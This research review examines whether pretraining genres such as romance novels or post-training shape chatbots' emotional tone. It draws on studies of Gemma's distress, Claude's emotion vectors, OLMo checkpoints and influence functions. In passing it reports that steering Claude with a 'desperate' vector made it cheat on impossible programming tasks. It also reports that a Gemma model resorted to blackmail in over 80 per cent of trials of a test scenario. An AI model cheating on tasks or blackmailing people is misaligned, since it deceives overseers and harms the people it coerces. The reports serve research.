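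The nonfiction model is a better comparison, and the fiction model scores 19.2 points below it. The whole gap comes from lower scores on Norwegian language (commas, grammatical corrections and idioms) and on fairness and truthfulness. This comparison isn't perfectly matched either. The fiction collection is less than half the size of the nonfiction one, so the fiction model repeated its books more than twice as often in the same number of steps.

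The gain in variation is the closest this study comes to measuring style. The variation score combines vocabulary variety with sentence length and the proportion of long words. A model that had picked up brisk dialogue from novels would probably score well, whether or not the dialogue was emotional. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026) argue in *From annotation to reasoning* that the result leaves fiction's contribution to cultural interpretation unresolved, and they call for comparisons that control the amount of training. Fiction's contribution to tone is also unresolved and needs the same kind of comparison.

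The researchers never turned the fiction model into an assistant, but they trained some of their other models on about 5,000 example instructions and answers. Before this step, the model trained on all the copyrighted material scored 27.9 points higher than the model trained without it, and afterwards the gap was 13.0 points. A small amount of post-training removed about half of the difference that came from pretraining, at least on benchmarks.

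The measured effect of newspapers depends heavily on the experiment's design. In the Norwegian experiment, training on newspapers at the end raised the total score by 6.4 per cent, one of the largest gains. In *Register Always Matters*, the model trained only on news was among the worst. The languages and benchmarks also differed, but a genre can be useful alongside other data and still work poorly as the only training data. Results for romance could depend on the design in the same way.

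### Chatbots trained on old books

Nobody seems to have trained a chatbot only on romance novels, though it would be an obvious test. The nearest equivalents are chatbots trained only on historical text. Researchers build them mainly to study how models reason about events after their training data ends, and to represent the language and values of the past.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained the largest of these models, talkie, on English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). TypewriterLM's training text stops at 1913 (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, *A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). Trip Venturella trained Mr. Chatterbox only on Victorian books (Willison, *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*, 2026).

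| Chatbot | Pretraining text | Source of the chat training |
|---|---|---|
| talkie (13 billion parameters) | 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law | Etiquette and letter-writing manuals, cookbooks and reference works, followed by ratings and conversations from Anthropic's Claude |
| TypewriterLM (7.2 billion) | 54 billion tokens, almost all from library books | Replies built from the words of historical passages |
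| Mr. Chatterbox (340 million) | 2.9 billion tokens from 28,035 books | Conversations written by Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini |

None of these chatbots was trained on a single genre, since a library also holds law, science and philosophy. Luo and colleagues say they didn't systematically study the effect of the mixture. Chat training also makes the source of a chatbot's tone harder to identify. Letter-writing manuals often contain model letters of condolence, so if talkie answered the dog message like a Victorian uncle, the manuals could explain it just as well as the other 260 billion tokens.

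Modern models also influence the result. An earlier version of talkie was "speaking in listicles" after reinforcement learning, and Levine and colleagues accept that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. Venturella tried to avoid modern conversations by using dialogue from plays by Oscar Wilde and George Bernard Shaw, but there wasn't enough of it. Dialogue extracted from the Victorian books worked poorly.

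The most useful figures come from *Mr. Chatterbox (340M)*, the model card for a student project that replicated Mr. Chatterbox. It reports how several versions of one model answered the same 25 prompts. The versions share a base model trained only on British Library books from 1800 to 1899.

| Version | Replies that respond to the prompt | Replies in period register |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 84% |
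| Released chatbot | 76% | 92% |
| Alternative with a second stage of chat training | 84% | 16% |
| Same stage with a corrected learning rate | 64% | 96% |

The alternative version usually sounded like a modern assistant, a register that doesn't exist in nineteenth-century books. This supports the construction hypothesis, which holds that post-training can create a tone absent from the pretraining text. The last row complicates this finding, because correcting the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, restored the old register almost completely. Whether the books' register survived apparently depended on how strongly the chat training was applied.

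The evidence is thin, because a language model scored the replies and each reply counts for 4 percentage points. But a difference between 4 and 24 replies out of 25 is too large to be chance. It is harder to say whether the result applies to larger models, which can write in a much wider range of registers. The released chatbot's 92 per cent also doesn't come from pretraining alone, since its chat examples imitated nineteenth-century English.

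Training only on old text isn't the surest way to get an old style. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914 reproduced period style much better than a modern model. But on the *Chronologic* benchmark (2026), talkie was only modestly good at matching the style of a given decade. It beat some modern models but lost to OpenAI's GPT-5 series, which had far more varied training data. Evidently a model can learn a style well even if little of its training data is in that style, as the selection hypothesis would suggest.

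These studies measure period style, knowledge or reasoning, not emotional tone. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), for instance, asked people to predict talkie's moral verdicts. Tone would be easy to add, because Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* offers this twin as a base model for controlled comparisons. A researcher could calculate how much the log-probabilities of melodramatic and plain replies differ in each base model. The replies would need wording that was natural in both periods, and any difference between the models could still come from the period, the mixture of genres or the scanning errors in old books.

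### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied the share of romance, or of fiction in general, in the pretraining data and then measured the finished assistant's tone. Such a study is feasible with small models. The following design uses models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 20 billion tokens, of which romance makes up 0, 2, 5 or 10 per cent.

Ninety per cent of the corpus is the same for every model. The remaining 2 billion tokens are divided between romance and replacement text in proportions that vary by model. At about 120,000 tokens per novel, the 10 per cent model needs nearly 17,000 romances. The romance folder of BookCorpus is too small, since it would have to be used more than seven times to reach 2 billion tokens. Researchers should spread the novels evenly through training, because text at the end may have an unusually strong effect. They also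 have to remove romance from the shared 90 per cent as far as they can. Otherwise, romance could easily make up half a per cent of the "0 per cent" model's corpus.

One series of models should replace romance with other popular fiction, such as thrillers, matched for length, date and amount of dialogue, to test whether romance itself matters. A second series should use memoirs and popular history instead, which tests whether fiction matters. The two series can share the 10 per cent model, so there are seven mixtures in all.

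A seed is the number that determines a model's random starting values and the order of its training text. Two models trained on identical data with different seeds can differ in tone, and collecting more replies doesn't remove this variation. Suppose the rate of bodily signs of emotion varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 per 1,000 words. With five seeds per mixture, a comparison of two mixtures has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 2 per 1,000 words. Detecting a difference of 0.5 with the same probability would take more than 60 seeds per mixture.

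Seven mixtures with five seeds each make 35 pretraining runs. The OLMo-1B runs with 4chan text each took up to 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At that rate, all 35 runs would take about 6,700 chip-hours. Training a single model in *Register Always Matters* took 10,752 chip-hours, though on different chips.

In post-training, every model gets the same example dialogues and preference pairs, in the same order and with the same learning rate. Reinforcement learning is better left out, because each model would learn from its own replies and the data would no longer be identical. The researchers should post-train two copies of each base model, one with emotional conversations among the examples and one without. If romance in the pretraining data affects tone only in the copies trained without those conversations, a modest number of sympathetic examples is enough to cancel the effect.

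Researchers should test each model before post-training and after each step of it, using the same set of messages about grief, anger, distress and love. They should also ask each finished chatbot for a melodramatic reply, and count how many extra examples it takes to make melodrama its default.

| Measurement | Mixture | Selection | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's preference for melodramatic replies | Rises with romance share | Rises with romance share | Rises with romance share |
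| Finished chatbot's default tone | Rises with romance share | Flat | Flat |
| Quality of melodrama on request | Rises with romance share | Rises, mostly between 0 and 2% | Flat |
| Examples needed to make melodrama the default | Fewer with more romance | Fewer with more romance | The same for all |

The first row is a check on the experiment. If even the base models don't differ, the romance novels had no measurable effect and the other rows can't distinguish the hypotheses. The last two rows distinguish selection from construction only if the replacement text isn't melodramatic. Thrillers might be melodramatic enough to hide the effect, which is another reason for the second series.

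The mixture hypothesis also predicts that each added per cent of romance will raise the rate of bodily signs by less than the one before. In the earlier invented example of pet forums and romance novels, romance would have 0, 29, 50 and 67 per cent of the two sources' combined weight at the four shares. If replies in the style of the forums have 5 bodily signs per 1,000 words and those in the style of romance have 12, the chatbot's rates should be 5, 7, 8.5 and 9.7. The first 2 per cent of romance would raise the rate by 2, and the last 5 per cent would raise it by 1.2. The increase should be steeper for messages about love, which are more typical of romance novels. An equal increase for every kind of message would be hard to explain by genre shares.

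An experiment with five seeds could find "no significant difference" even if the true rate rose by 1 per 1,000 words. The researchers should therefore decide in advance how large a change would matter to users, and report whether the data rules out a change of that size.

The main weakness of the design is its scale. Models with 1 billion parameters are poor conversationalists, and leading chatbots go through far more post-training. A cheaper way to test a larger model is to continue training an existing open one, as de la Rosa and colleagues did. Researchers could train one copy on romance, one on other fiction and one on the model's original mixture, then post-train all three identically. This would probably exaggerate the influence of romance, because the novels would come right before post-training. If the three chatbots still sounded alike, it would be hard to argue that a few per cent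 of romance, spread throughout pretraining, has much effect on tone.

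## Comparing a model before and after post-training

Researchers can compare a model before and after post-training without training anything new, which is cheaper than training dozens of models with and without romance novels. Developers of open models often release the base model along with the finished chatbot, and a few also release the checkpoints in between. These versions share the same pretraining data, including the novels, so if they answer a bereaved dog owner differently, the cause must be post-training or the way the researcher prompted them.

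The comparison measures how much of the base model's tone remains after post-training. If the mixture hypothesis is right, most of it should remain. If the selection or construction hypothesis is right, post-training can change the default tone a lot. The comparison can't explain why the base model had its tone, because both versions have the same pretraining data.

### Getting a base model to answer

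To get a base model to reply to the dog message instead of continuing it, researchers can format the message as a dialogue, or they can write the first words of a reply and have every model continue from there (prefilling). They can also choose a task that suits both base and post-trained models, such as finishing a story. Any of these choices can affect the tone. For example, a reply that begins "Oh, my heart" will probably be melodramatic whichever model finishes it.

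The prompt can matter more than the post-training. Li and colleagues had base and post-trained models continue short stories. The base model received only the story, while the others also received an instruction to continue it in the same style. When the researchers gave the base model the same instruction in plain text, the variety of style across its continuations of stories from *The New Yorker* fell from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70. The first post-trained checkpoint was at 0.52, so the prompt accounted for more than nine-tenths of the apparent effect of post-training. The instruction made little difference for the other two sources of stories.

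Pretraining data also contains a great deal of chatbot prose. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked the base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 how it felt about the company retiring it. The reply included "I'm an AI assistant created by Anthropic to be helpful, harmless, and honest," which the model could not have learned from a novel. When a base model and a finished chatbot console people in the same way, the base model may have learned the manner from transcripts of earlier chatbots. Its tone would then come from its pretraining data, but originally from the post-training of those chatbots. Comparing checkpoints can't distinguish this from the influence of human writing.

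### Distress after repeated criticism

Gemma models are open relatives of Google's Gemini, which sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, tested Gemma and other chatbots by giving them a task and rejecting every answer. One impossible task was to reach 156 from the numbers 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 along the way. Other conversations began with ordinary questions, such as what the capital of France is. The user usually replied with something like "No, that's not right", but in some conversations the user was angry, disappointed or sarcastic.

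Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the most negative quotation in each reply and rated it from 0 to 10. A mild apology gets 1 or 2, "I am going insane" gets 5 or 6, and the highest scores are for complete breakdown. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, rescored 260 of the replies, and 78 per cent of its scores were within one point of the first.

Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or more in over 70 per cent of the eight-turn conversations, compared with fewer than 1 per cent for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, but it stayed flat when the user only said things like "Okay" or "Go on". When the researchers kept the criticism but hid the model's own earlier replies, about 14 per cent of replies on the fifth turn of the puzzle conversations scored 5 or more, compared with about 80 per cent normally. Gemma's earlier emotional replies apparently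 made its later ones more emotional, an effect that a test scoring only first replies would miss.

To find out which stage of training was responsible for the distress in Gemma's replies, Soligo and colleagues took 20 distressed replies, half to puzzles and half to questions in words. They cut each reply off at its first emotional phrase and had Claude paraphrase the remaining opening so that it would no longer be in Gemma's style. They also made a shorter version of each puzzle opening, which stopped after 20 tokens, before any emotion appeared. The base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B and OLMo 3 32B each wrote 50 continuations per opening.

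The three base models scored similarly on puzzles, with none averaging above 1.5. Post-training raised distress in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. From the neutral openings, 6 per cent of post-trained Gemma's continuations scored 5 or more, compared with 2 per cent for base Gemma and none for post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

Some differences between the base models remain. On questions in words, 14 per cent of base OLMo's continuations scored 5 or more, against 8 per cent for Gemma and 5 per cent for Qwen. These differences could come from the three training corpora, but each figure is based on only ten openings. If continuations of the same opening correlate at 0.3, as in the earlier calculation for a message bank, the 500 continuations give about as much information as 32 independent ones, and the 14 per cent has a standard error of about 6 points. The order of the base models is also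 a poor guide to the order of the finished chatbots, since OLMo's base model expressed the most distress but its chatbot was one of the calmest.

The rise in Gemma is less certain than the fall in the other two. The researchers chose the openings from conversations in which the finished Gemma had gone on to express distress, so it was likely to do so again. They didn't choose openings based on base Gemma's responses, and paraphrasing the openings doesn't remove this bias. The gap between the finished chatbots is much more certain, because it is very large in ordinary conversations that don't use these openings.

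All of this concerns a chatbot's distress at its own failures. It doesn't show how Gemma would talk to somebody whose dog had died.

### Calming Gemma with 280 pairs

Soligo and colleagues then tried to train the distress out of Gemma. They collected calm replies by giving it encouragement, such as telling it that it was "naturally calm and centered when working through problems". Because 10.5 per cent of its replies still scored 5 or more, they kept only conversations in which every reply scored 0 or 1. They paired these calm replies with distressed replies to the same puzzles, which gave 280 pairs, and removed the encouragement from the text. They trained Gemma on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference tuning.

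The average share of replies scoring 5 or more fell from 35 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The pairs contained only number puzzles, but Gemma also became calmer with angry users and on questions in words. Its scores on tests of mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding didn't fall.

Supervised fine-tuning on 650 calm replies, mixed with ordinary examples, did not reduce the distress. Fine-tuning on replies in the style of an enthusiastic teacher made it slightly worse, and increased the average length of replies to questions posed in words from 321 to 704 words. The judge scores only the worst quotation in a reply, so a longer reply has more chances to score badly, which may explain part of the failure.

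The success with pairs fits the selection hypothesis well, because Gemma had written the calm replies itself and training didn't have to create a new tone. Post-training changed Gemma's default tone but left the old one available. When the researchers gave the retrained model most of an extremely distressed reply, 38 per cent of its continuations still scored 5 or more, about the same share as base Gemma's.

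The change also seems to involve more than word choice. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and the last ones are closest to the choice of words. Retraining only the last 20 or so layers had little effect, whereas retraining only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as retraining all of them.

However, a reply can rate as calm on this scale without being plain. One of the training replies with a score of 0 includes "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase" and has an exclamation mark in its first sentence, so it would score above 0 on a count of melodramatic features. A study of melodrama can use the same experimental design but needs its own scale.

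### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues studied the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who feel a given emotion, with 12 stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, or 205,200 in total. The stories could not name the emotion and had to convey it through behaviour, dialogue, thoughts, setting and "physical sensations and body language".

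The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each token. They mostly used a layer about two-thirds of the way up. Let a(s) be the average activity over story s from its 50th token onwards. The vector for an emotion e is

v(e) = average of a(s) over the stories about e − average of a(s) over all the stories

To remove patterns unrelated to emotion, they recorded the model's activity on neutral dialogues and found the main directions in which it varied, keeping enough of them to account for half of the variance. They then subtracted each emotion vector's components along those directions.

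One test message closely resembles the dog example. The user's dog "passed away this morning after fourteen years together", and the user doesn't know what to do with the dog's things. As intended, the message activated the "sad" vector, though it never mentions sadness. It also activated the "loving" vector, as did all eleven other test messages, including one about a colleague who steals credit. The researchers took these readings just before the model began its reply. In a related test, readings at that point correlated at 0.87 with readings during the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The activity therefore has more to do with the coming reply than with the user's mood.

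To test whether the vectors cause emotional language or only accompany it, the researchers steered the model by adding a vector to its activity or subtracting one while it wrote. In one conversation, a user believes that their paintings predict disasters. Without steering, the model politely listed reasons for doubt. With the "loving" vector added, it called the paintings "a profound gift of presence and love made visible" and ended with a yellow heart. When the researchers subtracted the "calm" vector, it swore and told the user in capital letters to see a psychiatrist.

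The paintings reply is a good example of overwrought sympathy. The model normally writes nothing like it, but researchers produced it by strengthening one direction inside the model. But steering doesn't always affect the tone of the text. Adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat far more often on impossible programming tasks, sometimes without any visible emotion, so a vector's activity is an imperfect measure of tone.

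### What post-training changed in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues measured the same vectors in the base and finished versions of the model just before each reply. The two sets of readings correlated at 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally charged ones. Squaring these correlations shows that one model's readings can account for 69 per cent of the variance in the other's for neutral prompts, but only 45 per cent for charged ones. The researchers' description of the two models as largely similar is fair for neutral prompts but rather generous for charged ones, which matter more here.

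They also subtracted the base model's reading for each emotion from the finished model's to see how post-training had changed it. The changes on neutral prompts correlated at 0.90 with those on charged prompts, so post-training had apparently caused much the same shift on both, though it was somewhat larger on the charged ones. Activity rose for low-arousal emotions such as brooding, reflective, gloomy and sad. It fell for more outward ones, both pleasant (playful, exuberant, enthusiastic) and unpleasant (spiteful, obstinate).

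The sample replies changed in a similar way. One user had given up most human company for the chatbot and asked it not to object. The base model expressed some concern, but also wrote that it was "honored by your trust" and hoped to keep up "our special connection". The finished model called the user's isolation a warning sign. In this pair, the base model sounds more like a romantic companion. But the published pairs are illustrations, and the comparison was designed around situations specific to AI assistants, such as flattery and questions about being shut down. Replies to a grieving user might have changed less, or differently.

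### Do the vectors come from pretraining?

Sofroniew and colleagues infer that these representations are largely inherited from pretraining, mainly because the vectors respond to any character's emotions, not just the assistant's, and show broadly similar activity in the base model. They therefore suggest curating pretraining data to give models a healthier emotional foundation.

The method used to build the vectors weakens this argument. The researchers had the post-trained model write the stories, then built the vectors from its internal activity as it read them. They assumed that each vector meant the same thing in the base model. If post-training had created or rearranged some emotional distinctions, this method could easily have missed the change. The stories also express emotion through bodies and gestures, as fiction does, so a vector might partly detect a fictional style. This is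 a smaller concern, because vectors built from dialogues gave similar results.

Building the vectors from a base model is a better test. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, did this with Gemma 2 27B, using the same recipe and 205,200 new stories. The main direction in which the vectors differed correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The second direction correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.67, compared with 0.66 in Claude. Hollowell doesn't count the arousal result as a replication, because it appeared only with all 171 emotions and in the later layers.

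Hollowell's follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), repeated the procedure on base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 in three sizes.

| Gemma 2 size | Match with human valence: base, post-trained | Match with human arousal: base, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.711, 0.764 | 0.499, 0.363 |
| 9B | 0.715, 0.777 | 0.577, 0.554 |
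| 27B | 0.720, 0.772 | 0.668, 0.578 |

None of these changes reached 0.15, which Hollowell had set in advance as the smallest meaningful difference. The changes were consistent, though, with valence matching slightly better after post-training and arousal slightly worse. The arousal column describes how the model arranges emotion concepts, not how excited its replies are.

Gemma's emotion concepts were mostly in place before it was trained as an assistant. This supports the inference about pretraining but is almost no evidence of which texts were responsible. Hollowell found much of the same arrangement in the embedding table, which holds the fixed list of numbers that represents each token before any layer has processed it. Vectors built from that table alone matched human valence ratings at about 0.5 in every model. Presumably almost any large collection of English would produce something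 similar, even without romance novels. Claude also wrote the stories in both of Hollowell's studies, so the results describe how Gemma represents emotion as Claude writes it.

*Gemotions*, an informal replication, built vectors for a post-trained Gemma 4 31B from 171,000 stories by a different model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Valence was again the main direction, so that result doesn't depend on Claude's prose or on a model reading its own work. The second direction separated hostile emotions from tranquil ones and didn't clearly correspond to arousal. Steering had little effect in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. The model did so in 86 per cent of trials without steering, 89 per cent with the desperation vector added and 82 per cent with the calm vector added. With 100 trials each, those differences from the unsteered rate could be due to chance. The replication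 didn't include a base model, so it can't test whether these directions are inherited from pretraining.

Post-training may rearrange emotion concepts more in some model families than in others. *Whether, Not Which* found that post-training grouped the representations more cleanly by emotion in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but less cleanly in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), post-training improved the separation between emotion vectors a lot in Llama 3.2 3B, slightly in Llama 3.1 8B and not at all in Mistral 7B.

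Pretraining data is therefore a sound basis for inferring which emotion concepts a chatbot has, but not for inferring its default tone. The tone depends on how active each concept is when the model replies, and post-training shifted those activity levels in Claude.

### Stories from four OLMo checkpoints

Comparing only two checkpoints can't show which step of post-training matters. Li and colleagues used four from the OLMo 3 family: the base model and the versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Each model continued the same human-written stories, cut off at four points between 40 and 90 per cent of the way through, and the researchers compared these continuations with the original ones.

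The table shows the percentage of sentences that expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity, the study's measure of high-intensity emotion. The figures in brackets are approximate words per sentence, calculated from the average lengths that Li and colleagues report.

| Who wrote the continuation | *The New Yorker* | Writing workshops | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human author | 41.0% (16) | 26.5% (12) | 23.2% (12) |
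| Base model | 79.2% (41) | 44.9% (29) | 33.4% (23) |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 36.6% (23) | 24.3% (14) | 25.5% (15) |
| After preference tuning | 22.0% (16) | 20.3% (13) | 18.4% (15) |
| After reinforcement learning | 20.7% (15) | 19.5% (13) | 17.3% (14) |

High-intensity emotion fell at every step for all three sources. It started well above the human authors' level in the base model and ended below it in the finished model. Li and colleagues suggest that the base model's excess reflects too much emotionally marked writing in web data. If so, the excess would be a direct effect of genre composition.

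Sentence length, shown in brackets, may explain the base model's excess. Its sentences were at least about twice as long as the human-written ones, and the excess was greatest where they were longest. The classifier gives each sentence a single label, and a 41-word sentence has more room for something surprising or angry than a 16-word one. The temperature was also fairly high, at 1.2, and base models can ramble at such settings. Scoring fixed blocks of about 15 words, generated at a lower temperature, would show how much of the excess remains.

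The first step also combines training with a change of prompt, because the base model was originally run without the instruction. Adding the instruction lowered the base model's figure for *New Yorker* stories from 79.0 to 68.9 per cent, about a quarter of the total drop from the base model to the next checkpoint. The instruction had almost no effect for the other two sources.

The fall after preference tuning is more convincing because both checkpoints received the same kind of prompt, and their sentences were almost equally long in the workshop and StoryStar stories. High-intensity emotion fell by 4 percentage points in the workshop stories and 7 in the StoryStar stories. Li and colleagues can't say which feature of the preference data caused this, but they cite a study that traced recurring names in AI stories to preference data rather than pretraining text. Reinforcement learning added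 little to the change.

In the *New Yorker* stories, sadness and loss rose from 2.0 per cent of the base model's sentences to 10.9 per cent of the finished model's, slightly more than the human authors' 8.6 per cent. Part of that rise is arithmetic, because conflict and surprise took up so much of the base model's total that they left less room for sadness. The finished model's fiction was still no less sad than the human stories, but it was less angry and less surprising.

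### Calmer in fiction, more distressed in conversation

Two studies' results for Gemma appear to conflict. Li and colleagues also tested other model families, and found that post-training reduced high-intensity emotion in all three kinds of story that Gemma 3 12B wrote, from 55.1 to 32.8 per cent for *The New Yorker*. But in Soligo and colleagues' tests, the post-trained Gemma 3 12B was among the models that expressed intense distress over number puzzles. Different measures can't fully explain this, because both include anger and annoyance. The better explanation is that post-training affects emotion differently depending on what the model is writing. It can make the narration of a story calmer while making the assistant more distressed about its own mistakes.

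OLMo is easier to compare because both studies used the same base model and the same finished chatbot. The chatbot was calmer than the base model in fiction and under criticism. Claude also moved towards lower arousal. Claude and OLMo's fiction both shifted from excited emotions to subdued ones, rather than losing emotion. A chatbot with this shift might answer the dog message with fewer exclamation marks and more sorrow.

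*Gemma Needs Help* most clearly supports the selection hypothesis. Similar base models became very different chatbots, which is hard to reconcile with a strong mixture hypothesis. Training on a few hundred pairs of Gemma's own replies was also enough to change its default tone. The results don't rule out the possibility that the original post-training constructed that tone, and Google hasn't described that training in enough detail for outsiders to examine it.

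The study of Claude also supports selection, since post-training mostly changed how strongly the model used concepts that were probably already there. The correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts gives the mixture hypothesis some support, because much of the base model's emotional pattern survives post-training, at least when the prompt isn't upsetting.

"Narrative Flattening" counts against the mixture hypothesis, because the finished model's fiction moved far from the base model's. It is less clear whether post-training selected an existing register or constructed a new one. In style, the finished model's continuations came very close to the human stories from StoryStar and the workshops, as if post-training had selected ordinary amateur fiction. But its level of high-intensity emotion was below that of all three human sources and varied by only 3.3 percentage points across them, compared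 with 17.8 for the human authors, a uniformity that either selection or construction could produce.

These studies show that post-training can override a base model's tone. None of them changed the amount of romance, or of any other genre, in the pretraining data, so they don't show how much the tone would have differed with other books in the corpus. They also didn't compare checkpoints on sympathy for a user's loss. OLMo would suit that test because all four checkpoints are available. Researchers could give each one the same emotional messages, first as a plain dialogue and then with neutral opening words such as "I read your message". If the base model's replies were melodramatic in both formats and the finished chatbot's were not, researchers could easily find the stage at which the melodrama disappeared. To learn where it had come from, they would have to search the training documents.

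## Tracing a tone back to training documents

Suppose a chatbot answers the dog message with "My heart is absolutely shattered for you!", and its developer has published all of the training data. A researcher who wants to know where the sentence came from could mean any of these questions:

- Which documents contain similar wording? A text search can answer this.
- Which documents would make the reply more likely if the finished model gave them slightly more weight? Influence functions estimate this.
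- Which documents would have changed the reply if they had been missing from the start? Only retraining without them gives a direct answer.

A sympathy-card website might contain the exact sentence from a chatbot's reply and have almost no influence on it, because the model already predicts such cards well and learns little from one more. A hospital scene in a novel might have more influence without sharing a phrase with the reply. Removing either could make no difference if ten thousand similar texts remain in the corpus.

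### Searching for matching text

Text matching searches the corpus for n-grams, or runs of consecutive tokens, from the output. To make this fast, a program first sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all the occurrences of "my heart is absolutely" next to each other, so the program can find them by repeatedly halving the list. Even with a trillion positions, this takes only about 40 steps. OLMoTrace, a tool from 2025, matches the outputs of OLMo models against trillions of training tokens. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) classes it with the methods that rely only on shared words.

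Finding a chatbot's phrase in a training document shows that the model could have learned it there, but not that it did. The number of matches in a genre also has to be compared with that genre's share of the training data. In a hypothetical corpus, romance fiction supplies 1 per cent of the tokens and contains a phrase 300 times, while forum posts supply 10 per cent and contain it 900 times. Most of the occurrences are in forum posts, but the phrase is more than three times as frequent per token in romance. Which genre looks like the source therefore depends on whether the count or the rate is reported.

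Looser searches find documents that resemble the output without repeating it. BM25, a standard formula for search engines, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Embedding models convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

In *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) tested how well this kind of similarity predicts a model's behaviour. They added paraphrases of 1,000 test questions to the fine-tuning data of Llama 2 7B, and its accuracy on those questions rose with the density of similar training text. The pattern was much weaker in pretraining data. When they measured density from a text's nearest neighbours in the corpus, Pythia 6.9B predicted texts in dense areas slightly better. When they measured it from a random sample of the corpus, the correlation reversed. Finding that romance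 novels are the nearest neighbours of a chatbot's reply is therefore weak evidence that they influenced it.

### Influence functions, with an example by hand

An influence function estimates what would happen if one document had slightly more weight in training, without repeating the training. Let f be the quantity to explain, θ the model's parameters, and L(z, θ) the model's loss on document z, which is high when the model predicts the document badly. The influence of z on f is

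I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

and adding one copy of z to a training set of N documents changes f by about I(z) / N.

The gradient ∇L shows how the loss on z changes as each parameter increases slightly. The minus sign is there because training on z moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The other gradient, ∇f, shows how f responds to each parameter. H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change, alone or in pairs. Its inverse converts the gradient from z into a parameter change that accounts for the rest of the training data, because changing one parameter to fit z may worsen the fit to other examples unless another parameter compensates.

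A model with only two parameters, a and b, makes a simple example. It gives either a melodramatic reply or a plain one, and the log-odds of a melodramatic reply are a + b·x, where x is 1 if the message reports a dog's death and 0 if it reports a check-up. In the 100 training exchanges, 10 of the 50 replies to check-ups and 25 of the 50 replies to deaths are melodramatic. The best fit is a = ln(10/40) = −1.39 and b = 1.39.

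The quantity to explain is D, the log-probability of the melodramatic reply to a death minus that of the plain reply. In this model D = a + b = 0, and its gradient with respect to (a, b) is (1, 1). The loss gradient for a melodramatic reply is (p − 1) · (1, x), where p is the model's probability of melodrama. This is (−0.5, −0.5) for a reply to a death, where p = 0.5 and x = 1, and (−0.8, 0) for a reply to a check-up, where p = 0.2 and x = 0.

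Each exchange contributes p(1 − p) to the top left entry of the Hessian, and exchanges about deaths contribute the same amount to the other three entries. Averaged over the 100 exchanges, the result is

H = [0.205, 0.125; 0.125, 0.125] and H⁻¹ = [12.5, −12.5; −12.5, 20.5]

with a semicolon between the rows. Multiplying H⁻¹ by the gradient of D gives (0, 8). A melodramatic reply to a death therefore has an influence of −(0 × −0.5 + 8 × −0.5) = 4, and dividing by 100 gives a rise in D of 0.04. A melodramatic reply to a check-up has an influence of zero.

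| Exchange added to the training set | Gradients multiplied without H⁻¹ | Estimated change in D | Change in D after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melodramatic reply to a death | 1.0 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| Melodramatic reply to a check-up | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Without the inverse Hessian, the reply to a check-up would look almost as influential as the reply to a death. The check-up reply does raise a, but b falls by the same amount because the model still has to fit the replies to deaths, so a + b doesn't change.

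A language model's Hessian has billions of rows, so researchers approximate it. They also add a small number, called damping, to each diagonal entry to keep the inverse stable. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used a tenth of the average eigenvalue, which in this example is 0.0165. With that damping, the estimate falls to 0.036 for the reply to a death and rises from zero to 0.008 for the reply to a check-up.

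The two-parameter model has a single best fit, and training reaches it. Neither is true of a large language model, so the formula no longer estimates the effect of retraining. Grosse and colleagues instead interpret it as estimating how the finished model would change if it adjusted to one more copy of a document while staying close to its current parameters and predictions. This may differ from the effect of leaving the document out from the beginning.

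### Explaining the tone rather than the words

If f is the log-probability of the melodramatic reply alone, the most influential documents may just be about dogs or things that happen in the morning. Using D as f removes much of this topic effect, because a document's influence on D is its influence on the melodramatic reply minus its influence on the plain one. The passages below are invented, and both replies have the same length. Each figure is the change from adding one copy of the passage.

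| Passage | Influence on melodramatic reply | Influence on plain reply | Influence on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post in a pet-loss forum | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Love scene in a romance novel | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Vet's advice page | 0.010 | 0.025 | −0.015 |

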